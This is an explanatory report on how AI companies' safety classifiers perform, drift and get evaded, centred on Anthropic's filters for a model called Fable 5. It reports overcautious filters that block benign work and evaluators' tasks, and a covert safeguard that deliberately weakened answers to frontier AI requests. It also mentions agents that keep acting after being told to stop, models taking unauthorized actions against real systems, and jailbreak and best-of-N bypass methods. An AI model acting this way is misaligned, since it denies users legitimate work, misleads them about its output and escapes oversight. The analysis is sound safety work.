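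The amount of text is harder to manage. If each of the 200 steps adds 1,000 tokens, a classifier that rereads the whole history at every step processes about 20 million tokens, while one that stores its earlier work processes 200,000. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier does this, but they cut conversations to 20,000 tokens, a tenth of the length here, when they compared probes with other classifiers. A second-stage classifier that first runs late in the task must also read everything up to that point, so a single escalation at step 200 takes at least as much computing as checking 200 separate exchanges of 1,000 tokens.

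## Which harms, languages and uses the filters cover

A filter does nothing about a request that falls outside its rules, is in a language it handles badly, or reaches the model by a route the company doesn't check. Coverage can mean the kinds of harm a filter looks for, the languages and media it can handle, the context it has for each decision, or the points of access it checks, such as apps, developer interfaces and other companies' cloud services. Platforms cover more kinds of harm than AI companies and have much more context. AI companies have put their strictest filters on a few subjects, where they block far more than a platform would.

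### Broad rules and narrow ones

Meta's rules cover many things that people do to each other online, including hate speech, nudity, bullying and fraud. In early tests of its newer AI systems, Meta found that one stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people into giving away their log-in details, none of which its review teams had caught. Another caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta doesn't report how many scams still got through, so the first system's recall can't be calculated.

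Claude Fable 5 launched with its strictest filters on three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. For the first two, Anthropic worried about uplift, meaning help people couldn't get from other sources such as search engines. Hate speech doesn't raise that worry because people can write it without help. Distillation was included because a competitor could release the copy without safeguards.

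### Four categories of cybersecurity request

Within cybersecurity, Anthropic trained Fable 5's classifiers to distinguish four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited** | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removing stolen data | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test its defenses), writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
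| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| **Benign** | Debugging, secure coding, installing patches, analyzing how malware works | Allow, apart from false positives |

Requests in the prohibited category help attackers much more than defenders, although defenders use some of the same techniques. The high-risk dual-use category covers work that many security professionals do every day. Anthropic says the legitimate cases differ from the harmful ones in who is doing the work and with what authorization. But a classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either, since users can falsely claim to have permission to test a network.

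For finding software flaws, the boundary also depends on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic illustrates this measure of uplift with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before then would have given an attacker something new, but today every security scanner detects it. The same request can therefore go from high risk to low risk over time. Platform rules don't usually depend on what is available elsewhere. Facebook's limits on nudity, for example, apply even if another site allows it.

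Anthropic also lists related activities that these classifiers don't cover: fraud and scams without malware, cheating in games, web scraping and automated purchases, and general financial crime, including theft from cryptocurrency wallets. Separate classifiers block some of these, and Anthropic doesn't consider others harmful. So a scam message, which is a central concern for Meta, may fall outside the cyber filters on one of the most capable AI models. This division is partly sensible, since a scam needs little technical skill, but strong cyber safeguards don't imply strong safeguards against online crime in general.

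### The safety margin

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately blocks some low-risk and benign requests as a safety margin, and this margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Suppose a classifier gives most harmful requests a score of about 0.8, and an attacker finds a disguise that lowers the score by 0.3. The disguised request, now at about 0.5, gets past a threshold of 0.7, but a threshold of 0.4 leaves enough margin to block it. The lower threshold also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.7.

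YouTube made a similar choice when it accepted more wrongful removals in 2020, but an AI company also expects its users to search for weak points in the filter. A jailbreak that gets a request only slightly past the threshold may unblock something in the margin that was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 were minor in roughly this sense.

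A better classifier would need a smaller margin. Anthropic has since narrowed the filters, and Fable 5.1 can look for software flaws but not write exploits for them.

### Why the topic doesn't settle the intent

Even a very good classifier would have trouble separating dangerous biology from legitimate medical research. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic also gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked all work with dangerous pathogens and toxins would have blocked both kinds of research, while one that allowed anything described as medical research would be easy to fool.

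Training on pairs of similar requests, as *HaloGuard 1.0* does, helps when the wording reveals what the person wants. But a classifier that reads only the text cannot distinguish a vaccine researcher from an attacker who sends exactly the same request, and an attacker who understands this will copy the researcher's wording.

Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It widened the filters for Fable 5 because it was concerned about well-resourced attackers and because models had become better at real laboratory science. In one test, Anthropic asked models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a type of virus used to deliver gene therapy. Its strongest models did better than specialized protein models, without training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and the shell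 problem alone doesn't reveal which use a person intends.

Anthropic gets the missing information from outside the conversation, through verification programs for the life sciences and cybersecurity. Organizations can apply through these programs for Claude Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with looser filters. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes both programs as recently expanded. Verification establishes who the customer is but not what each request is for, so a malicious employee at a vetted laboratory could still misuse the model.

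### Languages

Meta says its newer systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with around 80 languages before. These figures use different units, so they don't show how many languages Meta added, and neither measures how well the systems moderate each language. More than 5 billion people are online, so the remaining 2% is over 100 million people.

Tests of guard models show how large the difference can be. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from questions that health workers, lawyers, teachers and other experts in six African countries wrote to provoke bad answers. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for handling each question, and other models wrote conversations in which an AI followed or broke the rules. Google Translate then produced versions in ten African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. The table gives F1 scores on a scale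 from 0 to 100.

| Guard model | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Both in an African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| **gpt-oss-safeguard-20b** | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| **gpt-oss-safeguard-120b** | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| **CultureGuard** | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| **DynaGuard** | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| **Qwen3Guard** | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| **PolyGuard** | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
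| **Llama Guard 3** | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| **NeMoGuard** | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Seven of the eight models did worse in African languages, and NeMoGuard became almost useless. Translating the rules as well as the conversation helped some models but made the larger gpt-oss-safeguard much worse. A developer who writes a careful policy in Yoruba for Yoruba-speaking users could therefore get a worse filter than one who leaves the policy in English.

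Some of the drop may come from the translations. The researchers discarded translations that scored poorly on an automatic quality check, but native speakers reviewed only 20 examples in each of four languages. The sample for Nyanja, spoken in Malawi, had 39 test items. Models such as Llama Guard 3 also scored low in English because they apply their own fixed categories instead of the rules in the test.

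English is not always the safest language. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analyzed 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations were easier to jailbreak in English than in languages with little training data. The study measured whether the models themselves refused, not whether a separate filter caught the request, so it doesn't contradict the results for guard models.

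Developers can't easily collect labeled examples in every language, so they try to transfer what a classifier learns from one language to another. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups and trains a classifier on one or two well-documented languages from each, 13 in all. This needs much less labeled data than training on all 100, but how well the classifier works in the other 87 depends on how well the training carries over. A guard model described as supporting 100 languages may never have trained on safety examples in most of them.

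Adding translated attacks to the training data can teach a classifier to treat an unfamiliar language as a sign of an attack if most of the examples in other languages are harmful requests. Sap and colleagues found a similar bias in hate speech classifiers, whose labels depended partly on the speaker's dialect. *HaloGuard 1.0* avoids the language bias by including both harmful and harmless examples in each of its 46 languages.

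Covering fewer languages can be a reasonable choice if the developer is clear about it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa's larger guard model covers only six languages, and its F1 score is within a point of that of the strongest open guard model they tested.

### Images, video and sound

Platforms have moderated pictures and video for years, partly by matching uploads against known files. Guard models began with text, and some still can't process anything else. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), which tests systems that generate video with sound, compared seven existing guard models. Two read only text, and three read text and images. When a request combined text with a video, all five received only the text. If the text is "continue this scene", such a model has no information about the scene's content.

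Newer guard models can handle more kinds of input. *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes one that covers text, images, video and audio. It averaged 92.4% on prompts with images, compared with 76.1% for a related model limited to text and images, so adding video and audio didn't make it worse at handling images. Across all media, it scored 86.4% on prompts but 72.9% on answers. The lower score on answers is a concern for services that generate pictures or speech, because a harmless-looking prompt can still produce a harmful result.

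Audio is hard to filter from a transcript alone, because a transcript leaves out sounds such as a gunshot in the background or a voice that sounds like a child's. *AudioGuard* (2026) therefore uses one classifier for the sound itself and another for the meaning of the words. It reached 93.6% accuracy on a speech test and 86.2% on a separate public collection. The text classifier outperformed its base model in all 17 languages tested, with the largest gain in English.

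### What one exchange leaves out

A platform can examine the account behind a post, including its contacts and history, as well as the words of the post. Meta detects people posing as public figures partly from their profile details and posting patterns. In one test, its software identified a fake sporting goods store from the combination of a real company's logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Other users can report what the software misses.

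A generation-time filter normally has access only to the current conversation. This is enough to catch a request for ransomware, but not harm that someone spreads across many sessions. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of the same prompt. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter that checks prompts separately, at least one of 300 will succeed about 95% of the time. A monitor that compares the prompts would find a long run of almost identical blocked requests, probably before one succeeded.

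Later use of the output is harder to detect. Someone who asks for a hundred different reviews of a restaurant might be teaching a class on persuasive writing or planning to post fake reviews, and the text is the same in either case. A review site could notice that a hundred new accounts had posted about one restaurant on the same day, but the AI company can't see what happens after the user copies the answer. Keeping the conversation for longer doesn't help, because the missing evidence is on the review site.

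An agent can take a step that looks harmless but is wrong because of something that happened earlier. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that continues to act after its user has told it to stop. Similarly, deleting a file may be what the user wanted in one task and a serious mistake in another. A filter that reads the full history of the task can catch such mistakes, though reading a long history takes more computation.

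Companies try to recover some of the missing context by monitoring accounts afterward. For its most capable models, Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days so that automated systems can search across many requests for signs of espionage or extortion campaigns. By default, its employees can't read the stored conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged ones. A tamper-proof log records each time they do.

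This gives an AI company something like a platform's view of an account, but the company still can't see the user's contacts or the people the user may harm. It also comes too late to withhold an answer. An attacker who spreads the work over several months or several companies' models would leave only part of the pattern in any one company's records.

### Which points of access the checks reach

A filter's effect can depend on how a user reaches the model. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's own apps automatically sent flagged prompts to Claude Opus 4.8. Software that used the developer interface got a refusal unless the developer had turned on this fallback, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. A filter on a company's servers doesn't cover a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computer.

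Account monitoring has had larger gaps. Some businesses, including some that used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, had agreements under which Anthropic deleted their data immediately. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models and required 30 days of storage on every platform. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found that difficult to accept.

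Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which the customer stores the data in its own cloud account, Anthropic's software searches it for misuse, and the customer's staff review whatever the software flags. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 without data retention. But Anthropic argues that checking each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough, and that criminals sometimes use stolen business credentials. By that argument, its protection against misuse is weaker for these customers in the meantime. The company presumably considers established businesses less risky than anonymous users, which is plausible as long as the person using the account is an employee.

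OpenAI kept its zero-retention option and in August 2026 announced a similar system. Automated checks look for patterns across related interactions, while OpenAI's staff receive only the type and severity of a suspected problem. This protects confidential work but makes OpenAI depend on the customer to share details when a flag is unclear. A bank has good reason to investigate a stolen password, but a customer has no reason to investigate misuse it is planning itself.

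### Evaluators who couldn't test the whole model

Broad filters also obstruct people trying to measure what a model can do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 after its launch. Artificial Analysis, which compares commercial models, found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic's data retention rule would have exposed its secret questions.

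Each evaluator had to decide how to count blocked questions, and Vals AI used two methods. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.2% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.6% when every refusal counted as wrong. Its rank fell from second to 94th. The gap suggests that the filters blocked about 40% of the questions. On Vals AI's overall index, the two scores differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

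The higher score mixes the results of two models and the lower one mostly measures the filter, so neither measures Fable 5's own ability in science. Both are still useful for choosing a service. A biologist whose software has no fallback should look at the lower score, while someone who needs help with accounting can mostly ignore the difference.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* notes that safeguards probably lowered the model's scores on some tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, even though they are the same underlying model. The gap gives a rough idea of how much the stricter filters lower performance in practice, but outsiders without access to Mythos can't repeat the comparison. The filters also make it harder for outsiders to check whether a model is dangerous enough to justify them, because they block the relevant questions.

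### The free-expression objection

Some prominent people in AI criticized Fable 5's restrictions at launch. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI cofounder who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but thought its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Fortune, 2026). His complaint was about usefulness. A more basic objection is that a private company shouldn't decide which lawful questions people can get answered.

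A broad filter blocks much that is legal to ask, publish and teach. It acts before an answer exists, so nobody else can read the answer and dispute the company's decision, and the user generally can't appeal. People may also avoid sensitive subjects if they think a flag could count against their account. Access programs help professionals whose work a company can verify, but a novelist or a curious teenager may have nothing the company can check. Gorwa and colleagues' concern that automation hides political choices about speech applies here too, perhaps more strongly, because each block happens in private.

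Developers reply that the harm from a mistake could be catastrophic. Anthropic also argues that the alternative to a very broad biology filter was to hold Fable 5 back from everyone for weeks or months. Users whose questions trigger the filter can usually still get an answer from a weaker model. They can also look elsewhere or publish what they already know.

The reply is convincing for detailed help with pathogens, at least while a fallback is available. It is less convincing for the safety margin, which Anthropic itself describes as largely requests that are probably harmless. The argument about delay can justify a crude filter at launch, but not one that stays crude for years.

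If a vaccine researcher and an attacker ask the same question, the company can block both, answer both, or try to find out who they are. Filters that block fewer legitimate requests will often require identity checks or stored conversations, which reduce privacy and discourage free inquiry. Critics who object to both blocking and monitoring therefore have to accept that the company will help some attackers. That may be the right choice when the requests are about web scraping or cheating in games, but it is much harder to defend when they are about growing a dangerous virus.

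## Keeping the filters accurate after launch

An accurate filter becomes less accurate after launch if its developer doesn't update it, because people's language, the company's rules and the model it guards all change. Platforms have years of practice in correcting for this, using paid reviewers, appeals and users' reports. AI companies have fewer sources of corrections. Anthropic changed the filters on Claude Fable 5 several times in the model's first three months and publicly explained most of the changes.

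### Why classifiers go stale

A classifier is trained to estimate P(y | x), the probability that a text x has the label y, such as "violating". After launch, users may write texts unlike the training examples. This changes P(x), the mix of texts the classifier scores, and its estimates for unfamiliar texts may be poor. The correct label for a given text can also change, which researchers call concept drift.

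New slang changes the mix of texts a classifier receives. If teenagers invent an insult, an older classifier's training data has no examples of it, so the developer needs people who know the word to label posts that contain it.

A new topic can cause errors even when every word is familiar. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5% of honest questions about viruses and 0.01% of other honest questions, and one question in 1,000 is about viruses. Out of a million honest questions, it wrongly flags about 50 on viruses and 100 on other topics. If an outbreak makes virus questions ten times as common, the 50 becomes 500, and total false positives rise from about 150 to 600. A company that watched only its flag rate would see it quadruple but couldn't tell whether attackers or worried parents had caused the increase.

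Companies cause concept drift themselves when they change their rules. In March 2026, Meta announced that it would remove content about QAnon, a conspiracy movement, and Antifa, a loose far-left movement, when the content also contains signs of a threat. Old labels that record only a post's subject can't train a classifier on that rule until someone checks each post for signs of a threat.

A developer that replaces the guarded model has to retrain any activation probes. It can keep a classifier that reads text, but a more capable model may give more dangerous answers to the same questions, so the developer may want to block questions it used to allow.

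| What changed | Usual repair | What the repair requires |
|---|---|---|
| **Users' language** | Retrain on new examples | Labelers who know the slang or dialect |
| **Topics** | Add recent harmless examples, or adjust the threshold | Access to recent traffic |
| **Rules** | Relabel old examples or generate new ones | A clear written policy, and experts to check borderline cases |
| **Guarded model** | Retrain probes and retest text classifiers | The new model's activations, and tests of what it can do |
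| **Users' tactics** | Add the new trick to the training data | Somebody who finds the trick and reports it |

Even if a guard model reads its policy at run time, the developer needs labeled examples to find out whether a policy change worked.

### How platforms learn about their mistakes

Appeals reveal harmless posts that a platform removed. According to figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite, platforms reversed roughly 50 million of the 165 million decisions users contested in the first two years of the Digital Services Act. Some of the reversed decisions were reviewers' mistakes, but many could serve as training examples. These are especially useful because the first decision was wrong.

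Users probably appeal only a small minority of moderation decisions, because platforms make so many. Trujillo and colleagues collected 630 million statements of reasons, the notices that explain a moderation decision, which eight large platforms filed in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. A classifier retrained mainly on successful appeals would learn most from the kinds of people who bother to appeal.

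Users' reports show what the software missed. Meta removed more than 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. Meta's systems had not yet removed the other 8%, roughly 13 million ads, when someone reported them.

Reporting can be difficult, though. Research cited by Trujillo and colleagues found that the EU's procedure for reporting illegal content often asks users to classify it, although most have no legal training. EU law also gives a special role to trusted flaggers, which are organizations with expertise in illegal content, but they have limited resources.

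In late 2025, adjustments to Meta's detection software reduced the share of Facebook views that were of violent and graphic content from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, a drop of about a fifth. Meta said its overall rate of mistakes stayed about the same that quarter, apart from a bug that briefly more than doubled its false positives. It gave no separate rate for violent content, where any extra wrongful removals from the adjustments would have occurred.

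Fixing a bug is different from correcting for drift. Engineers can restore the earlier version of the software, and the company can put the posts back. It also has to keep the mistaken removals out of its training data, or the next classifier would learn that those posts break the rules.

It can be difficult to tell whether a classifier has become worse or the people checking it have changed their standards. Meta explained that the apparent rise in nudity on Instagram in late 2025 came from changes to reviewers' training and work. Meta is starting to use AI to measure prevalence, which could cause another jump in the figures. If that AI makes the same mistakes as the AI that enforces the rules, the violations both miss will disappear from the statistics.

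Corrections to the rules themselves can come from outside the company. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, also makes policy recommendations. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 of these and committed to implementing, or at least exploring, 80% of them.

### Fable 5's launch and suspension

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad. In the month before, it had moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company wanted to release the model quickly and planned to narrow the filters later. Flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and the user received a notice.

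Mitchell (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic splits Claude Fable 5 amid cyber risk fears* that Anthropic had separated the safety controls from the core model. This makes maintenance much easier because the company can replace a filter without retraining the model.

Users would not be notified when one safeguard took effect. A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker answers to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

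Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a leading model in such an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. By June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible.

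Willison (2026) reproduced Anthropic's explanation on June 11 in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. It describes a real tradeoff between visible and hidden safeguards. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard by changing their wording until the notice stops appearing, so the developer needs time to make it robust. A hidden safeguard gives attackers less feedback. Anthropic said it could therefore target the hidden version more narrowly, with very few false positives. When it made the safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.

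But a hidden filter also keeps users from reporting its mistakes. A researcher who gets a weak answer will probably blame the model or the prompt rather than suspect a false positive. Anthropic's belief that false positives were rare would therefore have depended almost entirely on its own tests. Under the new arrangement, users could see when a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and software that used the developer interface received a reason for the refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

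On June 12, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from accessing the models, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

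Anthropic's tests suggested that the bypass gave attackers little, since several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 had found. Anthropic believed the technique had only reached into the safety margin, but it still trained a new classifier to block it and worked with the government on the fix. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

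The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described the result as a fragile truce between the company and the administration.

### From the July return to Fable 5.2

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure measures recall on that technique only. Anthropic also acknowledged that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure for the increase. Even a small increase would be noticeable. If one more coding request in 200 set off the filter, a programmer who made 100 requests a day would get one extra false alarm every two days on average.

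In July, many users came to believe that Anthropic had made the model itself worse. An outside benchmarking company found the cause in a day, according to paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*. The model hadn't changed, but a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. paddo, a developer who blogs about AI tools, describes the switch as quiet, although Anthropic had said that users would get a notice. Perhaps many people missed the notices or didn't connect them with the drop in quality.

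On August 7, Anthropic announced a repair to the biology classifier. Over several weeks, its staff had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms with far fewer interruptions, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.

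Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted, so Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research. Requests in these areas now went to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. A better fallback model reduces the harm from each false positive, even if the classifier makes just as many. The fallback model also has to be safe enough to answer what the filter sends it, and paddo notes that in Anthropic's own attack tests of the next version, Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

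Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the release partly as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Fable could now look for vulnerabilities in source code, but according to tbreak, it still blocked penetration testing, writing exploits and searching compiled programs for flaws. Anthropic reported about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in its coding tool, Claude Code.

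Press coverage of the release also cited an 85% reduction in interventions on biology questions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) applies the figure to medical or biology questions, and tbreak applies it to harmless elementary ones. This is probably the August improvement, measured against the launch version, since a second cut of the same size would have left only about 2% of the original fallbacks.

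The filters on 5.1 were still far from precise. paddo points out that Anthropic attributed Fable's scoring 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench to cyber safeguards, although the coding test's tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic also found that 5.1's safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

Anthropic kept strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology when it released Fable 5.2 on November 9.

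### Moving the boundary or improving the classifier

An 85% drop in fallbacks can come from a real improvement in the classifier or just from a higher threshold. Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless requests form a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and its scores for harmful requests form a curve of the same shape centered on 3. The classifier flags every request that scores above 1. The table compares two repairs.

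| | Center of harmful scores | Threshold | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original filter** | 3 | 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| **Higher threshold only** | 3 | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| **Better classifier and higher threshold** | 4 | 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Raising the threshold cuts false positives by about 86%, whether on the existing classifier or on one that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Users would notice the same improvement either way, but the existing classifier would miss seven times as many harmful requests as before, while the better one would miss no more.

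A company can also reduce flags by changing its rules. If it decides that a certain kind of request is acceptable, the filter stops flagging those requests, and none of them counts as a miss. The change can be sensible, but the drop in flags isn't evidence that the classifier has become more accurate.

Anthropic's July repair expanded what the classifier blocked around one technique and caught some ordinary programming as well. One would expect this from a quick fix, because the developer has plenty of examples of the reported attack but may have few harmless requests that closely resemble it, so the classifier can learn to block both.

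The August repair looks more like an improvement to the classifier, because Anthropic spent weeks on new rules and training data and tested whether the new version still caught harmful requests. Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. It published the 85% figure but not recall before and after the change, so outsiders can't rule out that some of the gain came from missing more harmful requests. Some of the gain also came from intentional loosening, since the launch version had blocked questions that Anthropic already considered almost certainly harmless.

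The September change was partly a change of rules. In July, Anthropic had aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, and said its categories might change with experience. Two months later, it let users at every level of access ask the model to search source code for flaws. This decision must account for some of the 60% drop in interventions, because programmers who asked for such a search no longer set off the filter.

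At the same time, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for 5.1 because the new model was better at hacking. A wider margin normally causes more false positives, but Anthropic reported fewer than at Fable 5's launch. The new rules and a more accurate classifier must have more than made up for the wider margin. The next, more capable model may need an even wider margin, which could offset that improvement, so users may not see fewer blocks even as a developer's classifiers get better.

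### Complaints, bug bounties and stored conversations

An honest user of an AI service usually learns about a false positive from the notice and can complain, as users of Fable 5 loudly did. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

When a user appeals a platform's moderation decision, the platform has to reconsider that decision and reach a verdict, which it can count and reuse as a label. An AI company generally doesn't rule on individual complaints about blocked prompts. Those complaints may lead the company to rewrite its rules, as in August, but nobody can calculate a reversal rate from them.

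Users who wanted a harmful answer rarely complain when they get it, and a later victim may not know that AI was involved. Anthropic therefore depends on people who deliberately look for failures. Before launch, it ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders to find weaknesses, and participants found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test.

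If testers find universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one every 333 hours, the chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is e⁻³, or about 5%. The bounty's result of zero therefore can't rule out that a skilled attacker would need only a few months of full-time work to find one. The bounty does give the developer specific failures to repair when testers find them, which a flag rate does not.

After the July return, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a site for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It also announced a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. According to TechSpot, though, Anthropic temporarily paused external cyber evaluations after earlier Claude models took unauthorized actions against real systems during tests.

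Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale to decide which reported jailbreaks need urgent fixes. The scale scores a jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how easily they can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if it seems too low, but they can't reduce it.

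If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond what their existing tools provide, scoring stops and the level is 0. By Anthropic's account of the June report, Amazon's finding should score at or near this level, although it led to a suspension of almost three weeks. A shared scale might have prevented such a large response to a minor finding. But Anthropic drafted the scale after the suspension and has an interest in low scores for its own products, so the scale will be more useful if outsiders also score jailbreaks.

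Anthropic receives many complaints about false positives, most of them about small inconveniences. It rarely learns of misses, but a single report of one can lead it to take a product offline. A company that responds only to the latest feedback could easily loosen its filters for months and then tighten them too much in a week.

Stored conversations provide more systematic evidence. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days and uses them to find false positives and new attacks. Before releasing a retrained classifier, a company can in principle run it on recent traffic and have people check the cases where the old and new versions disagree. This requires far less labeling than checking a random sample, because most requests are harmless and both versions allow them, but it won't reveal attacks that both versions miss.

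Anthropic deletes almost all of these conversations after 30 days, which makes long-term comparisons harder. By August 7, it should have deleted most of its traffic from launch week. It can keep the rules, synthetic examples and test results, but these may not show how users' questions have changed. Deletion protects privacy, but it also means a company will know less about how its filters' errors change over time.

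### Verified access as an alternative to loosening

A more accurate classifier wouldn't help some users, such as a virologist whose request is correctly blocked under Anthropic's rules. Verified access instead sets different limits for approved people.

At launch, only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, the version with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic also planned to remove the biology and chemistry filters for a small number of researchers but keep the cyber filters. It has since opened a Life Sciences Verification Program, which lets professionals in the field use Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. A similar program covers cybersecurity.

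Unlike an appeal, verification happens before the user makes a request. One approval can spare a laboratory hundreds of blocked prompts, which is far more practical than appealing each one. But someone who fails the check, or has no institution to vouch for them, is still subject to the general filter and can't argue that a particular question was harmless.

These programs can also improve the general filter's precision without changing the classifier. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, the filter flagged 95 harmful ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. If 90% of the harmless flags came from specialists who then moved to verified access, about 500 would remain, and precision would rise from 1.9% to 16%. With fewer flags, the company could examine each one more carefully. The remaining harmless flags would come mostly from students, hobbyists and independent researchers, who have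 fewer ways to prove who they are.

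## Whether filters hold up against users who adapt

People who want to get past a filter adjust to it, as social media companies have found for years. Their experience suggests an argument about the filters around AI models:

1. Users learn what a classifier blocks.
2. They change the form of what they write but keep the meaning.
3. A classifier that stays the same therefore catches a smaller share of violations over time.
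4. The filters around AI models are classifiers of the same kind.
5. So these filters will lose recall too.

Even if every step is right, the conclusion applies only to a filter that its developer leaves unchanged. Developers do change their filters, and Anthropic, for example, had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5. So it also matters how quickly attackers get through, how quickly developers respond, and how much harm people can do in between.

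### Coded language on social media

Algospeak is wording that people choose so that others will understand it but moderation software won't recognize it. TikTok users have written "leg booty" for LGBT and "str8" for straight, according to *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of online dialect in New Zealand. The practice is older than TikTok. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) links the early use of leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking numbers and symbols, to attempts to avoid content filters. During the pandemic, people spreading misinformation in Spanish used leetspeak to disguise "vacuna" (vaccine).

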